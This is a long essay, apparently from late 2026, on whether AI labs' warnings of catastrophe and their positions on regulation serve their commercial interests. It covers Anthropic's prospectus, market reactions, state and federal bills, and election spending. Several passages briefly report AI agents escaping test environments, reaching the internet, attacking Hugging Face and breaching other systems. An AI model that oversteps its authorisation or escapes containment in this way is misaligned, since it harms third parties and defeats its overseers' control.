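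Karl Bode describes in *Selling You The End Of The World* how fear of AI might help sell it. He argues that alarmed headlines are free marketing, because they suggest that the software is far more capable than it is and that its makers are doing everything they can to develop it ethically. He also thinks that talk of runaway machines shifts blame away from the makers, since software that damages other people's computers would otherwise be seen as a badly made product. He suspects that the labs are trying to justify their valuations before selling shares, and the timing fits. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and *When AI builds itself* came out the same month.

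A single phrase can serve as both a warning and an advertisement. Quartz counted 12 uses of "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in Amodei's January 2026 essay. A defence official could read the phrase as a threat, while a company with a backlog of engineering work could read it as a product description.

Warnings of extinction might not put customers off the way a warning about Newport's truck would. A burning truck hurts its buyer, who could have avoided the danger by choosing another make. Extinction would kill a bank's staff whether or not the bank used Claude, so the bank gains no safety by refusing to buy it, and may conclude from the warning that Claude is very good at writing software. A warning that Claude might delete the bank's records would be much more like Ford's and would be very bad for sales.

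### Old worries, silent rivals and oil companies

David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian legislators that it was "demonstrably false" to call warnings about AI a corporate publicity stunt, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said researchers had worried about extinction for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, though he allowed that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This history, like Amodei's 2013 discussion of superintelligence, shows that the labs' leaders did not invent the danger to sell a product, though a company can also use sincere beliefs as advertising.

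If fear sold AI, more companies would probably use it. Mark Zuckerberg was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up. These examples are strong evidence against the idea that warnings of catastrophe sell AI in general, but weaker evidence against the idea that they sell Claude. Anthropic could profit from being known as the careful company because its competitors aren't trying to be, much as some carmakers advertise safety while others advertise speed.

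One of Newport's readers pointed out that oil companies knew by the 1970s that their product was dangerous and worked hard to hide it. Companies usually hide a danger that brings lawsuits and no sales. But while warming the planet doesn't make petrol a better fuel, an AI that could outwit its makers would probably be good at other difficult tasks too. Labs therefore have a commercial motive to be open about the danger that oil companies lacked, so their openness is weaker evidence of honesty than the comparison suggests.

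The timing of the warnings is also inconclusive. In October 2024, when Anthropic was raising money, Amodei published a long and mostly hopeful essay about curing diseases and ending poverty. Altman also sounded more cheerful as OpenAI grew. Executives who relied on fear to attract investors would have done the opposite. Both men became more alarmed in 2026 as their companies prepared to go public, but by then their AI agents had started breaking out of tests, which would also have alarmed honest executives.

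Labs' private pitches to investors are more informative. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), a source told Reuters that OpenAI had approached investors that October. The company reportedly told them that growth had accelerated since the launch of GPT-6 Astra, that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, and that price cuts on cheaper models had increased usage. If that account is complete, OpenAI based its pitch on growth and did not mention catastrophic risk.

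### Ninety-three pages of risk

Either side could easily read Anthropic's prospectus, the S-1, as proof of its case. In it, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Critics can call that doom trolling aimed at investors, while admirers can call it a brave statement against the company's interest. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages, or 28 percent, by Boston 25 News's count. SpaceX, which owns a frontier lab, gave them 38 of 277 pages, or 14 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In an earlier draft, Anthropic had devoted about 80 pages to risks and 48 to describing its business.

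Securities law explains much of this. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the material factors that make the shares a risky investment. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts consider both the probability and the size of the harm, so even a small chance of ruin can be material.

Buyers can sue over a prospectus that misstates or omits a material fact, and the company can't defend itself by showing that it took care. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83. If a danger it had left out of the prospectus came to light and the price fell 40 percent below that, buyers could claim up to about $32.5 billion, unless Anthropic proved that something else had caused the fall.

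Disclosing a danger protects a company because investors can hardly complain that it hid something it described to them. Courts may also dismiss complaints about an optimistic forecast if it came with specific warnings. Vague warnings give less protection, and a company can still mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to mention recent cybersecurity incidents, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) notes that it did.

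Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, observed in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. This doesn't make Anthropic's warnings insincere, but they aren't statements against its interest, because they help shield it from lawsuits. They are also poor evidence of a marketing plan, since lawyers would recommend them anyway.

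Before Anthropic's public filing, the website The State of AI predicted that the company would describe catastrophe as an ordinary business risk, because securities law treats financial loss as the worst outcome for an investor. Anthropic mostly did so, warning that it may develop models too quickly to evaluate them and that this could hurt its business. It also warns that an accident with any company's AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", and that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

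Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the S-1 plays the danger down, partly because of its wording. He objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as prosaic, and understates its own willingness to pay for safety. Journalists found the S-1 striking because they compared it with other companies' filings, which hardly ever mention human extinction. But Mowshowitz knows what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere, and the S-1's phrase "could pose" is mild compared with their estimates. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, as Mint's *25% Chance AI could be catastrophic, 75% chance it could thrive* reported. Evan Hubinger, who now leads Anthropic's alignment science, has put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent.

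If alarm attracted investors, Anthropic would probably have used it in its prospectus, but the prospectus is less alarming than what Amodei says on stage. Lawyers may have insisted on the milder wording, since nobody can document a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. The more promotional passages present Anthropic as unusually able to handle the danger, with a "different approach from that of a typical company".

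### What investors did

Amodei called for slower AI progress on Saturday 12 September 2026, and Altman and Musk agreed with him. On Monday Nvidia's shares fell 3.36 percent, cutting its market value by $177 billion, and the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML fell 7.25 percent, according to 凤凰网's *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026). Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that investors had begun to separate companies that need endless spending on AI from companies that could profit by cutting it. Investors seem to have treated the call as news about chip orders rather than human survival.

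Even this evidence is hard to interpret, because share prices had other reasons to fall. Nvidia had already lost about 5 percent over the four previous trading days. Mint's *US market crash* reports that investors also expected the US central bank to raise interest rates that week. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2 percent, but Altman had just said that OpenAI would not list in 2026, which would have disappointed its shareholders anyway. The Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion in two days and then recovered. Hindustan Times attributes the recovery partly to excitement about a new Meta product and partly to assurances from Amodei and Altman that their companies would not cut investment. Investors were evidently more comfortable with a slowdown in which labs kept buying chips.

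Investors also have a reason to ignore the risk of extinction. If AI kills everyone, thezvi remarks, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. A warning of extinction should therefore lower a lab's valuation only if it makes a halt to AI development, a lawsuit or the loss of customers more likely.

Anthropic's 93 pages of risks didn't scare investors away from its listing in November. The company had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share and got $83. The shares opened 34 percent higher and closed the first day up 17 percent, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). But there are simpler explanations for the demand than the appeal of catastrophe warnings. Revenue in the first half of the year had grown 1,300 percent. An analyst quoted in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) thought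 some buyers didn't want to miss a rare opportunity, and one firm estimated that index funds, which buy automatically, would take up to 30 percent of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value also changed for ordinary financial reasons. The Paypers reports that in early October prospective buyers thought the company might be worth $2 trillion. They lowered their estimate to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply. Anthropic might have been valued more highly if Amodei had kept quiet. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might discount the shares because a public benefit corporation must weigh other goals against profit. But the effect of the warnings can't be measured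 directly, because there is no otherwise identical company that never gave them to compare with Anthropic.

### Customers and recruits

Sales figures don't separate the effect of warnings from the effect of products. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when Amodei's warnings were loudest. Zvi Mowshowitz considers that disappointing by Anthropic's standards and blames unpopular models and a strong competitor, GPT-6 Astra, so customers were apparently comparing products and paying little attention to the warnings.

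Michael Burry called the September warnings "hype and puffery" and a cover for slowing growth, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026). He was right that Anthropic's growth had slowed, but the company still earned more in three months than in the previous six, so it had little need to hide the slowdown.

The argument about hiring is plausible but rests mostly on reasoning rather than data. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* describes Anthropic's theory that being at the frontier lets it hire the best alignment researchers. A researcher who fears AI would presumably also prefer an employer who admits the danger, but may leave when the employer's conduct falls short, as Jacob Coxon did. Comparing the share of candidates who accepted Anthropic's job offers before and after a prominent warning would provide much better evidence. The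 effect on public trust could be tested by polling the same people about a lab before and after it issued a warning, and comparing them with people who hadn't heard it.

### Pauses that followed break-ins

What the labs did in 2026 should reveal more than what they said, because a lab gives up more by stopping work than by writing an essay. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In late September it paused training of its most capable models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A lab that stops training gives its rivals time to catch up, and one that withholds a model loses the revenue from it.

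But OpenAI had compelling reasons for both pauses. The August pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The September one came after an agent escaped a secure test environment and reached the internet, hours after the company admitted that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Australia's deputy prime minister called an earlier breach of a government health website "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation", a fault that would worry business customers too. OpenAI also released a different model on 22 September.

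In August, Anthropic also stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier training for several weeks, but only after it had discovered that its own agents had broken out of a supposedly isolated test. These pauses are good evidence that both companies take rogue agents seriously. They are weaker evidence of what executives believe about extinction, because a company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation might have done the same.

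Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026, which he attributed to safety, is harder to explain as damage control. It also cost less than it might seem, because private investors were still interested. The Paypers reports that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. An index of chip companies had fallen 29 percent between late June and late July, so waiting might also have made financial sense.

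### Amodei's essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that labs "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, and acknowledges that such warnings get Anthropic accused of hype. He proposes three steps. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes that Anthropic committed to taking only one of them alone, which is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that METR now has. Labs in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic and authoritarian governments would try to coordinate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei does not mean labs should stop training models.

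He cited the Hugging Face attack, but no accident or official forced him to write the essay, and it carried some risk for Anthropic. The company was in talks with Nvidia about a large investment in the listing when the essay helped to reduce Nvidia's value by $177 billion, though Nvidia eventually invested anyway. President Trump, whose government buys AI and could regulate it, dismissed the critics of AI as "very negative forces".

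A joint slowdown might even be profitable. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch them, and they would probably keep that lead if everyone slowed equally. Billy Leung, an investment strategist quoted in Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama's *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (2026), said slower progress would help companies make money from what they had already built. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, thought the calls for caution were meant to win over investors. Amodei may have been sincere, but he asked for a slowdown on terms his shareholders could accept.

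### The promise Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned the promise most likely to hurt its business. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pledge to pause costs a lab nothing while its models are weak and a great deal of revenue once they become dangerous, and Anthropic dropped the pledge as its models approached that point. One could argue that a lone pause would only help less careful labs, but the change removed the best opportunity to learn whether Anthropic would accept a large business loss for its beliefs.

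Apart from the six-week training delay that Amodei announced after the listing, Anthropic has mostly declined to slow down unless others do, which is understandable given its finances. It owes about $450 billion for computing power over seven to ten years, or between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi. Its revenue is about $67 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns in the S-1 that slow growth could leave it short of cash, because customers pay according to use while many of its costs are fixed. But it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it could afford to stop for several months. The main harm to its business would be losing ground to competitors.

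Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed within a week. The releases are consistent with the essay, which said progress would still seem fast, but they also show that the company depends on releasing new models. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic said that new models drive customer use and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. It has also said that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research computing in a sample week in July.

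Anthropic made a real sacrifice in its dispute with the US government, but the dispute was about what customers may do with a model that obeys them, not about warnings of catastrophe. Early in 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors too. Even Bode, who thinks little of the labs' warnings, credits Anthropic with a hint of backbone over military use. Anthropic would have had the same dispute if Amodei had never mentioned extinction, and a lab that often warned of extinction would have avoided it by selling to the military without conditions.

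### Which warnings could pay

A warning is most likely to help a lab when it presents AI as immensely powerful and the lab as the company best able to manage it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in the month of the listing, Amodei (2026) writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and on the societies that govern it. That is a reasonable belief, but it also gives customers a reason to buy from a lab they consider careful. The benefit lasts only while the lab seems careful, and Anthropic tells investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand. If one of a lab's own agents breaks into a hospital's computer systems, the lab will look worse than its rivals if it has constantly talked about rogue AI.

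A call for all labs to slow down together might protect the leaders' position and let them spend less, but it could also annoy their suppliers and slow the growth that pays for their computing. A lab that asked the government to stop it from training its next model would gain very little. Customers don't want long contracts with a company that may have to close, and its employees' shares would lose value.

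Labs can issue milder warnings at little financial risk as long as governments aren't inclined to act on them. Suppose a warning leads customers and investors to value a $1 trillion lab 1 percent more, or $10 billion, and a government halt would cut the lab's value by 30 percent, or $300 billion. On average, the lab gains from the warning unless it raises the chance of a halt by more than 3.3 percentage points. Trump rejects a slowdown, so an essay by Amodei probably raised that chance by much less. If a future president were ready to halt training on the labs' advice, the same essay could cost Anthropic far more than it gained, and publishing it then would be much better evidence that Amodei meant what he wrote.

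## Where venture investors and frontier labs want different rules

Most of the rules that legislators have proposed for AI would make developers publish safety plans, pay for audits or report accidents. These requirements fall far short of a halt to development. A large company can gain from them if they burden its smaller competitors more, which is why proponents of the hype thesis are suspicious when a lab supports regulation. Economists developed the theory behind this suspicion long before anyone applied it to AI.

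### Airlines, Sunday drinking and coal mines

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their own regulation and shape it for their benefit. One of his examples was American air travel, where the regulator had not allowed a new major airline since its creation in 1938. Each existing airline had millions of dollars at stake and could afford lobbyists, while each passenger lost a few dollars on a ticket, too little to make it worth finding out why.

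Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how rules of this kind win public support. Some American states banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained a day without competition from legal sellers. A politician could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists.

In his 2023 essay, Andreessen cast the labs' chief executives as the bootleggers. He thought they would make more money if the government approved a few AI suppliers and protected them from start-ups and free software. But Yandle's theory doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong about drink. It also allows for people who lose money from a ban. Licensed liquor sellers, for example, had as much reason to oppose Sunday closing as the bootleggers had to support it, and Andreessen's own firm is in roughly the sellers' position.

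In 1983, Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a related strategy called raising rivals' costs. A company can profit from a cost that it also pays if that cost hurts its competitors more. In a well-known American court case, large coal companies were accused of agreeing to high union wages for this reason. Smaller mines had fewer machines and needed more workers for each tonne, so the same wage hurt them more.

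### A $10 million audit

Suppose a law makes every developer of advanced AI buy a yearly audit for $10 million. The audit would cost a lab with $50 billion in revenue 0.02 percent of that revenue, but it would cost a start-up with $100 million in revenue 10 percent, which could be its whole profit. If the law removed one serious competitor, the lab might sensibly spend more than $10 million lobbying for it.

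If the law exempts every company with less than $500 million in revenue, the start-up pays nothing and only the lab bears the extra cost. The smallest company that has to pay loses 2 percent of its revenue. A venture firm may still dislike the law, because it makes most of its money from the rare start-up that outgrows the exemption, but it can no longer argue that the audit would drive small companies out of business.

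The exemption doesn't make the lab's support much of a sacrifice either, because 0.02 percent is trivial. Delay would cost the lab far more. If an auditor delayed a model by one month, and that model would have raised revenue by 10 percent, the lab would lose about $417 million. Labs should therefore care more about who can stop a release, and for how long, than about audit fees.

Existing laws and bills exempt smaller developers from some requirements. California's SB 53, the transparency act that took effect in 2026, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House in July 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office, such a company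 needs an annual audit only if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Continuous outside assessment begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion. A start-up with no product but enough funding to spend that much on research would therefore fall under Anthropic's rules but escape the FRONTIER Act's audits. Anthropic may want such companies covered because they could be dangerous and could also become competitors.

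### Who should want what

A closed lab sells access to its models and keeps their parameters secret. An open-weight developer publishes the parameters, so anyone can download and change the model. If these two developers and a venture firm that has invested in hundreds of start-ups all cared only about money, they would probably take the following positions.

| Rule | Venture firm | Closed lab | Open-weight developer |
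|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for advanced models | Against | For, if sure of getting one | Strongly against |
| Yearly audits | Against, unless start-ups are exempt | Tolerates them | Against, if altered copies count |
| Liability for harm that users do | Against | Against | Strongly against |
| Limits on open weights | Against | For | Strongly against |
| Export controls on chips | Divided | For | For, if its main rivals are Chinese |
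| Preemption | For | For, if the federal rules are mild | For, if the federal rules allow open weights |

Licensing is the proposal most like the airline regulation Stigler described, which kept out new competitors. In May 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead and could expect a licence, Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Licensing benefits an established lab only while the government is friendly, since officials who can keep newcomers out can also refuse to license the lab's next model.

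Audits and licences are both awkward for an open-weight developer, because it cannot take responsibility for thousands of altered copies. Liability is a bigger problem, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, whereas a closed lab can close the account of a customer it catches planning a cyberattack. A size exemption for audits wouldn't protect a start-up from a lawsuit, so open-weight developers, closed labs and start-ups all have reason to welcome the framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026. Under that framework, as described in Mondaq's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda*, states could not penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

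Limits on open weights are likely to divide venture investors from closed labs more than any other rule. Free open-weight models let start-ups avoid paying a lab, and they hold down the price labs can charge everyone else. But Andreessen Horowitz also owns shares in OpenAI, so limits that raised its start-ups' costs would also raise the value of one of its larger investments.

Export controls keep advanced American chips from Chinese labs and leave more of them for American ones. Anthropic supports the controls, as predicted, but OpenAI has stopped supporting them, according to thezvi. Amodei counts his support among the things Anthropic has done for safety at a commercial cost. It annoyed the White House and Nvidia, Anthropic's supplier, but slowing Chinese competitors also helps Anthropic's business, so this is one of his weaker examples. Nvidia simply wants to sell more chips. *November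 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

Preemption, a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject, is hard to judge without knowing what replaces the state laws. Matt Schruers heads CCIA, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his argument that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most. That is plausible for rules a start-up must follow to sell a chatbot in 50 states, but much less so for safety laws that exempt start-ups.

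Congress could also set a floor, which would leave stricter state laws in force, or a ceiling, which would override them. If a federal audit cost $10 million and California required another $5 million of testing, a lab would pay $15 million under a floor and $10 million under a ceiling. With a ceiling and no federal duties, it would pay nothing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI considered an earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal safety framework so far. But in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he judged that it would do more harm than good as written, because it overrode so many state laws.

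### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 1047 was the first large test. The 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required safety plans, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. It also let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it, although hardly any start-up trained models that expensive. Meta, which at the time published the weights of its best models, objected that the bill would discourage open releases.

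OpenAI and Google opposed the bill too, and OpenAI said such rules should come from Washington. If Andreessen were right about the bootleggers, the biggest closed labs should have welcomed a law that only rich companies could afford to obey. Anthropic came closest to welcoming it. The company asked for changes, including weaker enforcement before any harm had occurred, and after legislators adopted some of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

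SB 53 followed in 2025 without the audits. It mostly requires large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that Anthropic endorsed it because Washington was too slow. OpenAI said after the signing that it was "pleased" with the law as a path towards harmony with federal rules, according to a letter by the California congresswoman Matsui (2025) opposing preemption. A lobbyist for Andreessen Horowitz still complained that the law could squeeze out start-ups, which is hard to reconcile with its revenue threshold.

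Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) independently supports the claim of danger, reporting that Anthropic's lobbying against a federal ban on state AI laws had already angered White House staff. The Senate removed that ban by 99 votes to 1. In November, a draft presidential order, published in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, blamed state laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". However, Anthropic was already publishing safety policies of the kind SB 53 demands, so it had to change little to comply, and the law stopped rivals from doing less.

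In 2026, OpenAI first supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, as the table predicts. After its employees objected, it dropped that bill and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger safety bill, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. It also suggested that SB 315, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier developers, could set the standard for federal law. Andreessen Horowitz owns part of OpenAI, but a group it supports opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act.

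OpenAI's strategist Chris Lehane calls this use of state laws "reverse federalism". Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, notes that OpenAI has also asked California to toughen a law it once fought, and that the company consistently wants to write the rules itself. This explains OpenAI's changes of position better than general support for regulation or opposition to it, though OpenAI might have behaved the same way if it had sincerely become more worried after its agents hacked Hugging Face.

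### The bill Anthropic drafted

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the bill would require safety frameworks, reports on new models and regular outside evaluation. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent danger above the threshold in California's transparency act, which is 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

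The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give the government more power by letting the Commerce secretary suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for a renewable 90 days on a full one. Courts would review the order afterwards. A lab that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, which is only about 7 percent of daily revenue for a lab that takes in $50 billion a year, but wilful violations would also be crimes.

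Both bills would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. This was a reversal for Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* quotes the company's June statement that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority ...".

Safety advocates were furious. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collected their objections and concluded that Anthropic worried more about rules being enforced against it than about the government being unable to enforce rules against anyone. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode thought the draft might make it harder than it is under existing law to get a court to stop a dangerous model. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" overall, but was struck that evaluators would need no government licence. Labs could choose and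 pay their evaluators, so he expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

Anthropic had a particular reason to fear officials with broad powers. The Pentagon had cut it off in February, and in June the government used export controls to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. Bullock accepts that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit the powers of an executive they didn't trust. That is a fair argument for judicial review, but not for taking powers away from states too, since California had not suspended access to any of Anthropic's models.

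Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino promised to revise the preemption clause so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also said that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any bill that did not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. Anthropic may have offered to preempt state laws to win their votes, and advocates of safety rules may also have to do so. But Anthropic made the offer before anyone had publicly forced it to, and the concessions suited its business.

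### The 2026 elections

Two political networks spent money on opposite sides of these disagreements. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million on the midterms. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit. Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm gave Leading the Future $50 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Anthropic gave Public First's parent group $40 million, equal to about five hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. That was about half of the $80 million the group had raised, according to Scripps News.

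The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost in June. Leading the Future later endorsed the RAISE Act itself, *Transformer* found, so either it had changed its mind about the law or it had opposed Bores to warn other legislators against writing similar laws.

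Bores's defeat also hurt OpenAI. Employees warned on internal message boards that the company's ties to the super PAC were harming its reputation and could drive talent to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ لضغوط* (2026), which relays a Semafor report. The Brockmans then backed out of a second $25 million donation. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Brockman called the super PAC a "distraction" at OpenAI. A lab needs researchers who worry about AI, and a venture firm mostly doesn't, so this kind of pressure can lead a lab to diverge from its own investors.

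OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. That may be true, but *Transformer* reported that Lehane advised on setting up the super PAC and that the head of an affiliated nonprofit named OpenAI as one of his funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company gave any money.

Public First's parent, Public First Action, is a type of nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. By April 2026 it had passed its super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors other than Anthropic whom it would not identify, according to *Transformer*'s *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Voters can't tell whether those donors hold lab shares. Leading the Future discloses the donors to its super PAC, but not those to its nonprofit. *Transformer*'s criticism of Public First is more credible because its main funder supports AI safety work.

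In NDTV Profit's count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported won, with two races still undecided, compared with ten of Public First's 17. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* points out that Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats in the general election, so these figures are a poor measure of influence. Some of the winners it supported may also go against its funders' wishes. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

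Democrats won both houses of Congress, and two thirds of voters told an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan's office announced on 19 November that the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would become a floor, which would let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. Opponents of regulation still have an advantage, because a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and Democrats hold 56 seats. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that in early December legislators had not settled whether federal law should override state laws at all.

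### What is left of the capture argument

Labs haven't consistently lined up against start-ups and their investors, though Andreessen's version of the argument depends on that division. OpenAI, Google and Meta were his firm's allies on SB 1047. By the middle of 2026, OpenAI was endorsing state laws that groups close to Andreessen Horowitz opposed, while its president was still one of the largest donors to the firm's super PAC. Anthropic was paying for a campaign against preemption in the same month that its own draft bill turned out to contain it. The investors don't consistently side with small companies either. Masnick points out in *ai policy* that Andreessen sat on Meta's board for years while his firm promoted what it calls a "little tech" agenda.

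The labs have also done little to raise small rivals' costs. The safety laws that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed exempt small companies from their main duties, and neither lab has made limits on open weights a condition of its support. Anthropic also wants to cover start-ups that spend heavily but sell nothing. That proposal comes closest to Andreessen's cartel, but it would affect only companies with at least $1 billion a year to spend.

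Stigler's broader claim, that companies shape rules to suit themselves, fits the evidence much better. OpenAI supported a liability shield, and Anthropic wrote a bill under which it could pick its own auditor and the government would struggle to stop its models. But these proposals lighten the labs' own burden, and people who hold the hype thesis usually accuse the labs of wanting the opposite. Andreessen Horowitz has also sought lighter rules, for longer and with more money. Anyone who discounts Amodei's arguments for regulation because his company would help to write it should discount Andreessen's arguments against it just as much.

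## What studies in other fields show about stakes and judgement

Anyone who discounts what Amodei or Andreessen says about AI rules has to decide by how much. Nobody has measured how much shares or a reputation distort an AI executive's judgement. But researchers have measured the effect of similar stakes on law students, drug companies, psychotherapists and people guessing how much money is in a jar.

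### A motorcycle accident in Texas

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues described the best-known experiment of this kind in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Participants read 27 pages of testimony from a real case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. They guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same material, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of the actual figure, $30,560. They then bargained in pairs over a settlement. Half of the pairs learned which of them would play the plaintiff and which the defendant before reading the testimony, and the others learned only after writing down their guesses.

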